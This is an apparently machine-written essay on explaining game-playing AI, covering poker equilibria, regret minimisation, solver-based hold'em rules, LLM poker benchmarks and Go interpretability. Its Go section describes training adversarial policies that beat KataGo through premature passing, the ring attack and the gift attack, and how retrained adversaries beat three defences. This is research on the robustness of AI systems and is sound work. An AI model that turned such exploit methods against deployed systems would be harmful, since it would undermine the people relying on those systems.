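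In every equilibrium, player 1 bets 2 with a winning hand. With a losing hand, player 1 bets 2 two thirds of the time and otherwise checks. Player 2 calls a bet of 2 one third of the time. Because player 1 never bets 1, player 2 can call that bet with any probability $p$ from 1/2 to 2/3 in equilibrium. Below 1/2, player 1 would start bluffing with bets of 1, and above 2/3, player 1 would start betting 1 with winning hands. Ganzfried proves that four older refinements, including trembling-hand perfection, rule out none of the values in this range.

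His own condition leaves one value. Suppose player 1 does bet 1. With a winning hand, this mistake costs player 1 $\tfrac23 - p$ compared with betting 2. With a losing hand, it costs $2p - 1$ compared with checking. Player 2 gains whatever player 1 loses but doesn't know which mistake has occurred. The smaller of the two gains is largest when they are equal:

$$\tfrac23 - p = 2p - 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \tfrac59 .$$

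Either mistake then earns player 2 an extra 1/9. This gives player 2 a good reason, based on its own payoff, to choose 5/9, which the equilibrium conditions alone did not provide. The reason still depends on the opponent being rational apart from the one visible error. A player who thinks small bets usually come from bluffing beginners should call more often.

The condition doesn't single out one of Kuhn poker's equilibria. They differ only in player 1's strategy, and player 1 acts before seeing any action by player 2. Every action player 2 might take later has some probability in equilibrium, so player 1 has no observed mistake to reason from.

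Player 1's equilibrium strategies have the same value against a sound opponent, but player 1 could still choose between them by guessing which mistakes player 2 will make. If player 2 wrongly calls every bet with the jack, betting the king wins player 1 an extra chip in the one deal in six where player 1 has the king and player 2 the jack. Always betting the king then raises player 1's average from −1/18 to 1/9, while never betting leaves it at −1/18. If player 2 instead wrongly bets the queen after every check, never betting raises the average to 1/9 and always betting the king leaves it at −1/18.

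### How regret minimisation finds an equilibrium

Kuhn found his solutions by analysis. Larger games require a computer program, and most strong poker programs have relied on some form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Poker players now try to extract rules from strategies computed by later variants of CFR.

The method builds on regret matching. After each round, the program works out how much more it would have earned with each alternative action and adds this regret to that action's running total. In the next round, it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. In Neller and Lanctot's rock-paper-scissors example, a player who throws rock and loses to paper has a regret of 1 for not throwing paper, which would have tied, and 2 for not throwing scissors, which would have won. The player therefore throws paper next with probability 1/3 and scissors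 with probability 2/3.

CFR keeps such totals for every information set $I$. Let $v^t(I,a)$ be the value of always choosing action $a$ there in round $t$, and $v^t(I)$ the value of the current mixture. Both are weighted by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions lead to $I$. The total regret after $T$ rounds, and the probabilities for the next round, are

$$R^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v^t(I,a) - v^t(I)\big], \qquad \sigma^{T+1}(I,a) = \frac{\max(R^T(I,a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R^T(I,a'),0)} .$$

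If no total is positive, all actions get equal probability.

The first rounds for player 1's jack in Kuhn poker are short enough to work out by hand. This version goes through every deal instead of sampling them, starts with every action at one half, and leaves out the one-in-three chance of getting the jack, which multiplies every regret equally:

| Round | Probability of betting | Value of betting | Value of checking | Total regret, bet | Total regret, check |
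|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

In round 1 player 2 folds half the time, even with the king, so bluffing with the jack does better than checking. The program then bets the jack every time in round 2. But player 2's totals have changed too, and player 2 now calls every bet with the queen or the king. Bluffing now loses 2 chips, so the regret for not checking grows and the probability of a bluff falls to 0.375 in round 3.

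This procedure never uses the equation $b_K = 3b_J$. The totals for the jack depend on how often player 2 calls, but not on what player 2 gains by calling. Because the program plays both sides, it also keeps totals for player 2's queen, but it never compares them with the jack's totals and has no step for making player 2 indifferent.

It still reaches an equilibrium because of a general fact about regret. Suppose that after many rounds neither player could have gained more than ε per round by using any one fixed strategy throughout. Let $\bar u$ be player 1's average payoff over those rounds, and let $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ be the players' average strategies. Then no strategy earns player 1 more than $\bar u + \varepsilon$ against $\bar\sigma_2$. Since the game is zero-sum, player 1 also earns at least $\bar u - \varepsilon$ by playing $\bar\sigma_1$, whatever player 2 does. So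 neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the pair of averages, and as ε shrinks, the averages approach an equilibrium.

Neller and Lanctot warn that people often misunderstand this point. The average strategy converges, but the strategy can keep changing sharply from round to round, as the strategy for the jack did in the first three. The equilibrium explanation therefore applies to an average that the program may not have played in any round.

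### What the equilibrium does explain

The finished strategy for Kuhn poker is a table with 12 rows, one for each information set. To play, the program finds the row for its card and the betting so far, then draws a random number. A faithful explanation of a bluff is that the row for "jack, first to act" gave betting a probability of, say, 0.2 and the random number fell below it. This explanation is complete, but it hardly helps anyone understand poker. The explanation in terms of player 2's queen is far more informative, but it doesn't describe any step the program carried out in play or in training.

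A defender of the equilibrium explanation can reply that it may explain why training settled where it did, even though it was never meant to describe a single step. If the average strategy bluffed too often, player 2 would build up regret for folding the queen and start calling more. Bluffs would then lose more than checks, and regret for not checking would bring the bluffing rate down. Too little bluffing would set off the opposite changes. On this view, indifference is a resting point of the learning process, and the program does not need to represent it.

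The reply seems right to me as far as it goes.

 It also makes a testable prediction: if the stakes change and the program trains again, its frequencies should move to the new equilibrium. Goykhman (2018), in *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker*, ran CFR on a similar game at three different stakes. Each player gets a number from 1 to 100, the first player checks or bets, and the second player calls or folds. The theory fixes how many of the middling numbers the second player should call with in total:

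| Ante and bet | Predicted | CFR result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 22 | 22.9 |
| 1 and 4 | 15 | 15.3 |
| 8 and 1 | 46 | 46.2 |

The close match at all three stakes is good evidence that the equilibrium conditions explain where training ends up.

They don't fully explain the result, because the second player in this game has many equilibrium strategies, which spread the total over the middling numbers in different ways. Goykhman found that CFR arrived at an arbitrary one. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful strategies in a large population and combines them with occasional random changes, usually came close to the equilibrium strategy that profits most from the first player's mistakes. He attributes this to the random changes, which kept producing flawed opponents, so strategies that profited from their mistakes won more and survived. Explaining why a program calls with 60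 but not with 40 would therefore require knowing which algorithm trained it, since both choices can belong to an equilibrium.

The reply also depends on the kind of game. Abou Risk and Szafron (2010), in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*, note that CFR is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games in which players forget nothing they have learned. According to Ganzfried, CFR has failed to converge to an equilibrium in a simplified three-player poker game.

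## No-limit hold'em: turning solver output into rules

Kuhn poker's equilibrium strategy fits in a 12-row table. No-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker in recent years, would need far more rows than anyone could read. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards then appear in three stages: three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. Players bet before the flop and after each stage, and can bet any amount up to all their chips. If at least two players remain at the end, the best five-card hand wins the pot.

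Serious players study no-limit hold'em with solvers, programs that compute an approximate equilibrium. Turning a solver's output into rules people can use has proved harder than computing it.

### What a solver returns

At any decision, a solver gives the probability and expected value of each action for every pair of private cards the player might hold, but it doesn't give reasons for these numbers. For one hand discussed below, the solver's strategy is to call 63 percent of the time and raise the other 37 percent.

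The opponent sees the same raise whichever raising hand the player holds, so the solver's frequencies for one hand depend on the player's whole range, meaning all the hands the player could hold and how likely each one is after the betting so far. Nobody can therefore work out the reason for those frequencies from that hand alone.

Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, solve a small game that shows this. The pot holds one chip, each player gets a card numbered from 1 to 10, and the higher card wins. Player 1 can check or bet one chip. The equilibrium they find for player 1 changes with the cards the players tend to get:

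| Player 1's card | Both players get any card with equal probability | Player 1 gets only a 1 or a 10, player 2 always gets a middling card |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check | Bet half the time |
| 2 | Bet half the time | |
| 3 to 8 | Check | |
| 9 | Bet | |
| 10 | Check | Bet |

No card beats the 10 in either game, but player 1 always checks it in the first game and always bets it in the second. In the second game, player 1 also bets half of the 1s, so one bet in three is a bluff. Player 2 risks one chip to win two, so calling breaks even. How often player 1 bluffs with a 1 depends on how often player 1 holds a 10.

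### A rule for the whole range

Many strong players decide how often to call using the minimum defence frequency (MDF). If the opponent bets b chips into a pot of P, then

$$\text{MDF} = \frac{P}{P+b} .$$

Against a player who calls this often, a bluff that cannot win if called gains P when the player folds and loses b when the player calls, and it breaks even on average. The formula agrees with Kuhn poker, where a pot of 2 and a bet of 1 give an MDF of 2/3, and player 2 at equilibrium calls two thirds of player 1's bluffs.

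The formula fails when the bettor usually has the better hand. A player who always holds a 1 against an opponent who always holds a 10 should never call. Ganzfried and Chiswick therefore add the bettor's range advantage (RA), which is the probability that the bettor has the higher card, counting a tie as half. They solved 100,000 random versions of their game for each of three bet sizes and fitted formulas to the equilibrium calling rates. The one they recommend is

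$$\text{calling rate} = \min(\text{MDF},\; \text{MDF} - 0.5\,\text{RA} + 0.25) .$$

For a bet the size of the pot and a range advantage of 0.8, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.25, or 35 percent. Its mean squared error was 0.0032, a typical error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 0.0086, or about 9 points, for the MDF alone.

A person can apply this rule at the table but still has to choose which hands to call with. The rule also explains less than the MDF, which follows from the bluffer's payoffs, because its correction for range advantage is a line fitted to data. When the range advantage is 1, the caller always loses, yet the rule still gives a calling rate of 25 percent against a pot-sized bet. Ganzfried and Chiswick found a two-part version that removes this error but preferred a single formula. Some of the calling rates in their data may also depend on which of several equilibria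 the algorithm found.

### Splitting a hand's probability among branches

In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) try to explain individual hands in the full game. They collected over 250 million decisions from a commercial solver, about 16 million on the flop and 235 million on the turn, all with two players left in the hand. They then fitted a surrogate model to the solver's frequencies.

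An ordinary decision tree, such as one grown by VIPER, assigns each state a single action, so it can't represent a mixed strategy. The researchers' Mixed-Strategy Decision Tree (MDT) instead divides a hand's probability among the branches. Its input is a list of 156 numbers that describe the board, the betting, the pot, the two ranges and the hand itself. One of them is the hand's equity, which is its chance of winning if the players compared cards. Several come from the solver's calculations, including the hand's expected value and the difference in value between calling and raising.

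Each node of the tree uses at most five of these numbers to calculate a probability for each of its branches. Each leaf stands for one action. The probability of reaching leaf l is the product of the branch probabilities on the way there, and the probability of an action is the sum over the leaves that stand for it:

$$\rho_l(x) = \prod_{(n,c)\,\in\,\text{path}(l)} p_{n,c}(x), \qquad \hat\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{l\,:\,a_l = a} \rho_l(x) .$$

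Here x is the input and $p_{n,c}$ is the probability of taking branch c at node n. In one of the paper's examples, a player holds the king and nine of diamonds on a flop of 4, 3, 3. The first node sends 73 percent of the probability down one branch, the next two nodes pass nearly all of it on, and the fourth sends 81 percent of what remains to a leaf for checking. That leaf receives 0.73 × 0.81, or 59 percent. When the other leaves are included, the tree checks 61 percent of the time and bets 39 percent, while the solver checks 59 percent of the time and bets 41 percent.

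### Contrast with a hand that folds

The second part of the method looks for what would have to change for the solver to play a hand differently, which the numbers along a route through the tree don't show. It searches for comparison hands with the same board and betting, and keeps those that the solver plays differently and that take a different route. It then finds the first node where the routes separate and turns the numbers used there into a written rule.

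Wang and colleagues consider a flop of 8, 6, 5 where the player holds a ten and a nine of different suits. The player has bet, and the opponent has raised. Only a seven would complete a straight. They compare this hand with the jack and four of clubs, which also needs a seven and which the solver always folds.

Ten-nine is a better draw than jack-four. If a seven comes, ten-nine makes the best possible hand, while jack-four makes a lower straight that loses to anyone holding a nine. The tree separates the two by the strength of the draw, the hand's expected value and its equity relative to the range. Ten-nine has a draw strength of 0.30, compared with an average of 0.13.

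The researchers asked GPT-5.5 for the solver's frequencies with and without this rule. They scored its answers by the distance

$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \lvert \pi^*(a) - \tilde\pi(a) \rvert ,$$

where A is the set of available actions, π* is the solver's strategy and $\tilde\pi$ is the model's prediction.

| | Call | Fold | Raise | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 63% | 0% | 37% | |
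| GPT-5.5, cards and betting only | 12% | 88% | 0% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.5, with the summary numbers | 7% | 91% | 2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5, with the contrast rule | 59% | 0% | 41% | 0.03 |

Without the rule, the model correctly described the hand as a draw with two cards higher than any on the board, but still folded it nearly nine times in ten.

### Results across eight set-ups

Wang and colleagues ran the same test on about 100 hands with eight set-ups of Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. They hid the solver's answer for each test hand and left out comparison hands whose frequencies were close to that answer.

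| What the language model received | Average distance from the solver |
|---|---|
| Public situation and hand | 0.211 |
| The same, plus the summary numbers | 0.256 |
| The same, plus the hand's route through the tree | 0.173 |
| The route and the contrast rule | 0.100 |

With three actions to choose from, the fall from 0.211 to 0.100 means the models misplaced about 15 percentage points of probability instead of 32. The model's most probable action matched the solver's in 76.1 percent of cases with the rule, up from 57.2 percent without it. Even in 230 cases where a model chose the right top action under all three conditions (the bare situation, the route and the rule), the rule reduced the distance from 0.125 with the route alone to 0.076.

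Many answers are missing from the averages. With the contrast rule, three set-ups gave only 15, 29 and 68 answers that the researchers' program could read, and the first two have the lowest distances of all. The main result still holds in the five set-ups with nearly complete answers, where the average falls from 0.209 to 0.106.

A different test measured how well the tree itself plays. The researchers fitted new trees to two complete river endgames, small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The tree with five numbers per node could lose about 0.35 percent of the starting pot to best-responding opponents, and a version without that limit about 0.14 percent. These losses are small, but the researchers trained and selected the trees on the same two endgames. The test also involved no language model, so it doesn't show how well the written rules play.

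The last test used Liar's Dice, in which players bid on how many dice, including hidden ones, show a given number. The rule reduced the average distance from 0.174 to 0.105, but the route alone reduced it to 0.116. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contrast adds less here because a player can have only six private rolls, which leaves few comparisons to choose from. The Liar's Dice tree did not receive the solver's value for each action, so the method doesn't depend entirely on that information.

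### Does the rule explain the solver?

Wang and colleagues claim only that their rules help a language model predict the solver's frequencies for a hand it has not seen, and their evidence supports that claim. Most of the evidence has no bearing on whether the rules describe how the solver arrived at those frequencies.

The tree is a surrogate for the solver, so a rule taken from it can at best be faithful to the tree. Limiting each node to five numbers helps keep rules faithful, because the listed numbers are the only ones the node uses. A version without the limit came closer to the solver, with a distance of 0.057 instead of 0.087, but many small weights affected its choices, and a short list of reasons would have left them out.

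Even so, some of the traces printed in the paper are internally inconsistent. One sends 71.8 percent of the probability for ten-eight of hearts to a single leaf, marked as a check, but gives the tree's final strategy for that hand as 40 percent check and 60 percent bet. If each leaf stands for one action, the final strategy should check at least 71.8 percent of the time. Traces for several other hands have the same problem, and the paper doesn't explain it.

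Unlike the tree, poker solvers commonly find their strategies by reducing regret over many rounds, as in Kuhn poker, and that procedure doesn't require comparing ten-nine with jack-four. The tree also starts with some of the solver's conclusions. If ten-nine has a positive expected value and folding is worth zero, then continuing is already known to be better than folding. Expected values can't determine the split between calling and raising, because actions that an equilibrium mixes must be equally good. The tree has to get that split from patterns it found in the other numbers.

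The contrast also does not test the reason a strong player would give. According to Wang and colleagues, such a player knows that ten-nine has to continue so that the range still contains the best possible hand if a seven comes. This reason concerns the whole range, but the contrast keeps both ranges fixed and changes only the private cards. A researcher could test it by making all the other ten-nine combinations in the range always call, solving the position again, and checking whether this combination starts to fold.

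The prediction test may also leak the hidden answer, because the program keeps only comparison hands that the solver plays differently from the test hand. A language model might therefore do well just by predicting something different from the examples. Giving the model the route alone doesn't control for this. A better control would choose comparison hands by their routes, without using the solver's frequencies for the test hand.

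Other researchers can't easily repeat the hold'em work, because the solver's licence prevents the team from sharing its data in bulk. The paper doesn't name the solver but describes it as one of the best commercial ones. Philippe Beardsell, a co-author, works for GTO Wizard, which sells a poker solver. The Liar's Dice experiment is easier to check because the team can release the solver and data it uses.

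### How well language models play

The same company runs the main public test of language models at two-player no-limit hold'em, described in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). The models play against GTO Wizard AI, a program whose strategy is close to equilibrium. A statistical correction removes much of the luck of the cards, so a reliable result needs about a tenth as many hands. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, which won the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues reported that language models had progressed dramatically but that all of them remained far below GTO Wizard AI.

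Newer results come from *PokerSkill* (2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and two Claude models against the same program for at least 5,000 hands each. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL* (2026), a third-party listing, has these figures from May:

| Player | Loss per 100 hands, in big blinds |
|---|---|
| Slumbot | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 |
| PokerSkill's rule-based player, no language model | 13.2 |
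| Claude Opus 4.7 with PokerSkill | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | 5.7 |

The listing gives its numbers in big blinds per hand, which can't be right. Its figure of 194 for Slumbot matches the result of Provost and colleagues only if the unit is a thousandth of a big blind, so the table converts the numbers on that basis. On these figures, GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt lost less than a former champion program did, and GPT-5.5 combined with PokerSkill did much better than either alone. However, losses to a single opponent don't measure exploitability.

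### Fluent reasons, wrong frequencies

Language models are better at discussing poker than at playing it. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied the written reasoning of older models in two simpler poker games. GPT-4o called a king and ten of different suits weak and preferred to fold, although the hand had about 60 percent equity. A small Qwen model wrote that folding was best and then raised. Another language model scored such reasoning for factual accuracy and for consistency with the action. Every model fell short of the professional standard, though each score rests on only 20 samples.

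Training on good explanations improved models' writing style more than their play. Dai and colleagues trained a model on about 5,000 examples of professional-style reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to bring its play closer to a solver's. The model wrote more like an expert but still could not play accurately. They got their best results by letting the model call a solver for the action and the supporting numbers. Wang and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained a Qwen model on posts from a poker forum. The model learned terms such as "range" and "blocker" but kept explaining mixed decisions with stories about a single hand.

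One likely cause is that forum posts and coaching examples mostly discuss memorable hands and recommend one action, so they contain little about how often to take each action across a range. The usual reasons given for a poker action also don't specify a frequency. "The draw is weak and the opponent has raised" is a sensible remark about ten-nine, but it is equally consistent with folding 88 percent of the time and with never folding.

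A correct prediction can also come with a wrong explanation. For the king and nine of diamonds, Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted checking about 60 percent of the time, almost exactly the solver's figure. Its explanation was that the hand's "kicker" score of 0.64 meant a king, which made the hand too strong to use as a bluff. Under the definition in the prompt, a king scores 0.92 and a nine scores 0.64. The prompt also included the solver's frequencies for the king and nine of hearts, which were identical to those for the diamonds.

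## Go: superhuman programs that lose to a weak opponent

In Go, unlike in poker, both players can see the whole game. They take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

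### A game that needs no mixing

A rule against repeating earlier positions guarantees that every game ends. In principle, a computer could therefore work backward from the finished games, as it can in tic-tac-toe. Let V(s) be 1 if the player to move can force a win from position s, and −1 if the opponent can. (White usually gets extra points for moving second, including a half point that prevents draws.) Then

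$$V(s) = \max_a\,\big[-V(s_a)\big],$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move a. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A player who chooses at random among several moves gets the average of their values, which can't exceed the largest of them. Always playing a move with the largest value is therefore optimal. An opponent who knows the move in advance gains nothing, because V already assumes the best reply.

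A Go move could thus be justified by its true value alone if it wins and the alternatives lose. If several moves win, their values don't explain the choice among them. In practice, nobody can calculate V for the whole game, because Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions.

In a few Go positions, a person can prove which side should win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built one in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, with Black's stones in separate columns and two empty points between neighbouring columns. If White fills one of these points, Black fills the other and connects the two columns. Black can connect all the columns this way, then capture a large white group and win. A beginner can follow this argument, but KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, lost 40 percent of its games as Black when it played itself from this position.

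### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

That position would hardly occur in a real game. Wang and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that an opponent could reach by ordinary play from an empty board. KataGo learns and searches much as AlphaZero does. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, with a similar method but three changes:

- It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
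- Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
- It started from random weights and faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, then versions that searched more.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the adversary had no access to its weights.

The first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9 percent of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers blocked this trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and trained a new adversary against the patched version. It found a different attack, which also worked against KataGo without the patch:

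| Positions KataGo searches per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary searched only 600 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

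The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. A novice among the researchers beat it, and it ranked at about novice level in more than 2,300 public games on an online server. Amateurs therefore beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. No single rating scale can represent this circle, because each player would have to be rated above the one it beats.

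People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The adversary begins the attack with a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and often it doesn't detect the danger until one move before the capture. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any point before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

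More search helps, but only up to a point. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had played a losing move after searching 1,600 positions. When it searched 500,000, it found a winning move in eight. However, further training taught the adversary to set traps that take longer to close. The adversary then won games against KataGo searching a million positions per move, and in five positions from those games, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching a billion. In chess, by contrast, a search of about 2,000 positions recovered nearly all the solutions that Leela's network had overruled.

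### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had already introduced the first in December 2022, when they began starting a small fraction of its self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they trained a new program by self-play, using a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points at each layer, so it might have trouble with a shape that covers much of the board.

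The first two defences worked against the attacks used in training. KataGo with the hand-picked positions never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
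| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repetition. The other attacks are all variants of the ring attack. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but a program that has learned to handle one may still lose to another.

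The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same work, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27 percent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector, said that an earlier network had improved mostly in positions a few moves from the capture. An attacker could therefore still win by making the loss inevitable much earlier.

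Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a better result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They compared a convolutional network with one that also contained transformer layers, in 720 games that began from positions with rings. The original adversary beat the convolutional network 70.4 percent of the time and the one with transformer layers 23.9 percent. But the adversary had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to either network. Such a test proves little, since KataGo itself went from never losing to the original adversary to losing most games against a retrained one.

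Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, and suggest that self-play is a likely cause. Their results with a transformer support this, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The latest network they tested is from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for current versions of KataGo.

### "Because it is the best move"

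Self-play is a plausible cause because KataGo's value output learns to predict the results of games between copies of the same program. If both copies evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack or defend it. A 99 percent win estimate may then be a reasonable forecast of a game against a copy but completely wrong about the position's true value.

The positions are also rare. A contributor to the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in less than 0.1 percent of games. Judging them correctly would probably take a more complex algorithm, which may not be worth the network's limited capacity. Training puts little pressure on the network to learn it. If wins count as 1 and losses as −1, the largest possible squared error is 4, so being completely wrong about one training position in a thousand would add only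 about 0.004 to the network's average error.

"It plays this because it is the best move" is therefore a correct explanation of an ideal player's choice. For KataGo, the accurate explanation is that its search selected the move. In common positions, the ideal explanation is still informative about KataGo, because training rewarded good moves there and made them more likely. That connection fails in positions that self-play rarely reached. KataGo's developer, David Wu, describes strong Go programs in Scientific American as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

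Beating people doesn't show how close a program is to perfect play. The adversary's wins give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, and a better opponent might win more. A program can be compared directly with perfect play only where the right answer is known, as in the endgame puzzles that *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used to test KataGo.

### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

Could explaining the network have revealed the weakness? *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model* (Du, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to trace a Go skill inside a network. It studies the network of Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, without the program's search.

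Du chose the ladder, a tactic that beginners learn early. The attacker threatens to capture a group, and the defender has only one move that saves it for the moment. The attacker then repeats the threat one step further along, and the stones zigzag across the board until the defender reaches the edge and loses the group. If one of the defender's stones, called a "ladder breaker", already lies in the path, the group escapes.

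On 50 pairs of boards, Leela Zero gave the attacker's ladder move a typical probability of 39.7 percent without a breaker and 3.4 percent with one. Du then patched activations from the board with the breaker into the run on the board without it. With p for the ladder move's probability, the size of the effect is

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}.$$

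Zero means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it accounted for the whole difference. The network has 256 channels in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Patching channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 0.799, which corresponds to a fall from 39.7 to about 6 percent. The next most important channel had an effect of 0.157.

This is good causal evidence that information about the breaker passes through one channel early in the network. But the explanation covers only part of the skill. Channel 118 responds in almost the same way when there is no ladder on the board, so it doesn't detect ladders. Du studied only one of the four directions a ladder can take, though the others seem to have similar channels. Du also leaves mostly unexplained how the network computes the channel's values.

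Du used ladders of only two starting lengths because Leela Zero was much less accurate on shorter and longer ones. Players seldom play ladders out, so long ones are probably rare in training, which makes this failure a smaller version of the problem with rings. Du found it by running the network on more positions. Channel 118 explains how the network succeeds on the chosen lengths, but it doesn't reveal the errors on other lengths.

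### Could an explanation have come before the attack?

Du also showed that one can predict odd behaviour by studying a network's internals. The weights in the last layers suggested that high activations in the third row from the bottom would make Leela Zero more likely to pass. To test this, Du built a position with good moves in that row and rotated it to face each of the four sides. The four versions are equivalent in Go, but as predicted, the network gave passing a probability two to three times as high in one of them as in the others.

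A similar deduction might have revealed the programs' weakness with rings of stones. Wu hypothesizes that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone, and doesn't detect when the information has gone all the way around a ring. Suppose a ring has three liberties. After one circuit the count would be 3, and after another it would be 6, because the network would have counted the same liberties twice. On a line of stones, the information would stop at the ends. Anyone who had found this procedure in ordinary positions could have asked what it would do on a ring.

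A commenter on Du's post thinks that eyes, the enclosed empty points inside a group, would be easier to study. A group with two separate eyes is safe whatever surrounds it. If the network counted one eye twice on its way around a ring, it would judge the ring safe.

In practice, nobody made the deduction, although *Explaining AlphaGo* had already proposed a way to explain ELF OpenGo's evaluations in terms of combinations of stones. ELF OpenGo is also vulnerable to rings.

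Nobody exploited the weakness in the years after *Explaining AlphaGo* (2019) appeared, and Wang and colleagues learned of it only after training their adversary. Explanations of typical positions would seldom include a large ring, and a probe wouldn't have helped unless someone had thought to test for rings. Ju and colleagues used a probe to show that their convolutional network captured ladders poorly, but Go programmers already knew that ladders were a problem.

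After the attack had supplied examples, Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's network by comparing pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with the ring complete in one position and broken in the other. This difference barely affected the true state of the game but could change KataGo's evaluation dramatically. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. These channels showed no unusual difference when the ring was already broken in both positions, and they changed when KataGo trained on ring positions.

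These channels clearly respond to rings, but the comparison doesn't show that they cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues note that the networks with and without ring training already differ substantially around layer 21, so the error may start earlier. A causal test would patch the channels from the broken ring into the complete one and check whether KataGo's evaluation changes to match. No published study appears to have run such a test or traced the miscounting step by step.

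## Language models: the reasons written for a move

A language model can write a reason for any move in seconds, in words a beginner understands. Sometimes it receives a record of what a policy did and writes an account of why. The policy never receives this account, so the account can't have influenced the action. In other cases the language model is the player and writes out its reasons before giving a move. It processes those reasons as it produces the move, so they could be part of the cause.

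### Commentary on a lunar lander

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, tested seven language models as commentators on two simple physics games. In Cartpole, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Lunar Lander, a policy receives eight numbers, including a spacecraft's position, speed, tilt and rotation, and fires engines to land it on a pad.

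The prompt for each explanation contained the state, the policy's action, the effects of each engine, a list of common mistakes and an attribution score for each number in the state. These scores came from Integrated Gradients, which adds up how strongly the policy's output responds to a number as the input moves from a reference point to the actual state. The language model therefore received some information derived from the policy network, but not the network's weights or activations.

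Belouadah and colleagues compared three ways of producing the explanations:

- a single prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning;
- a tree search over drafts, in which the language model criticised, rewrote and scored its own explanations four times;
- fine-tuning on 500 examples per game, which the model o1-preview wrote and the researchers checked.

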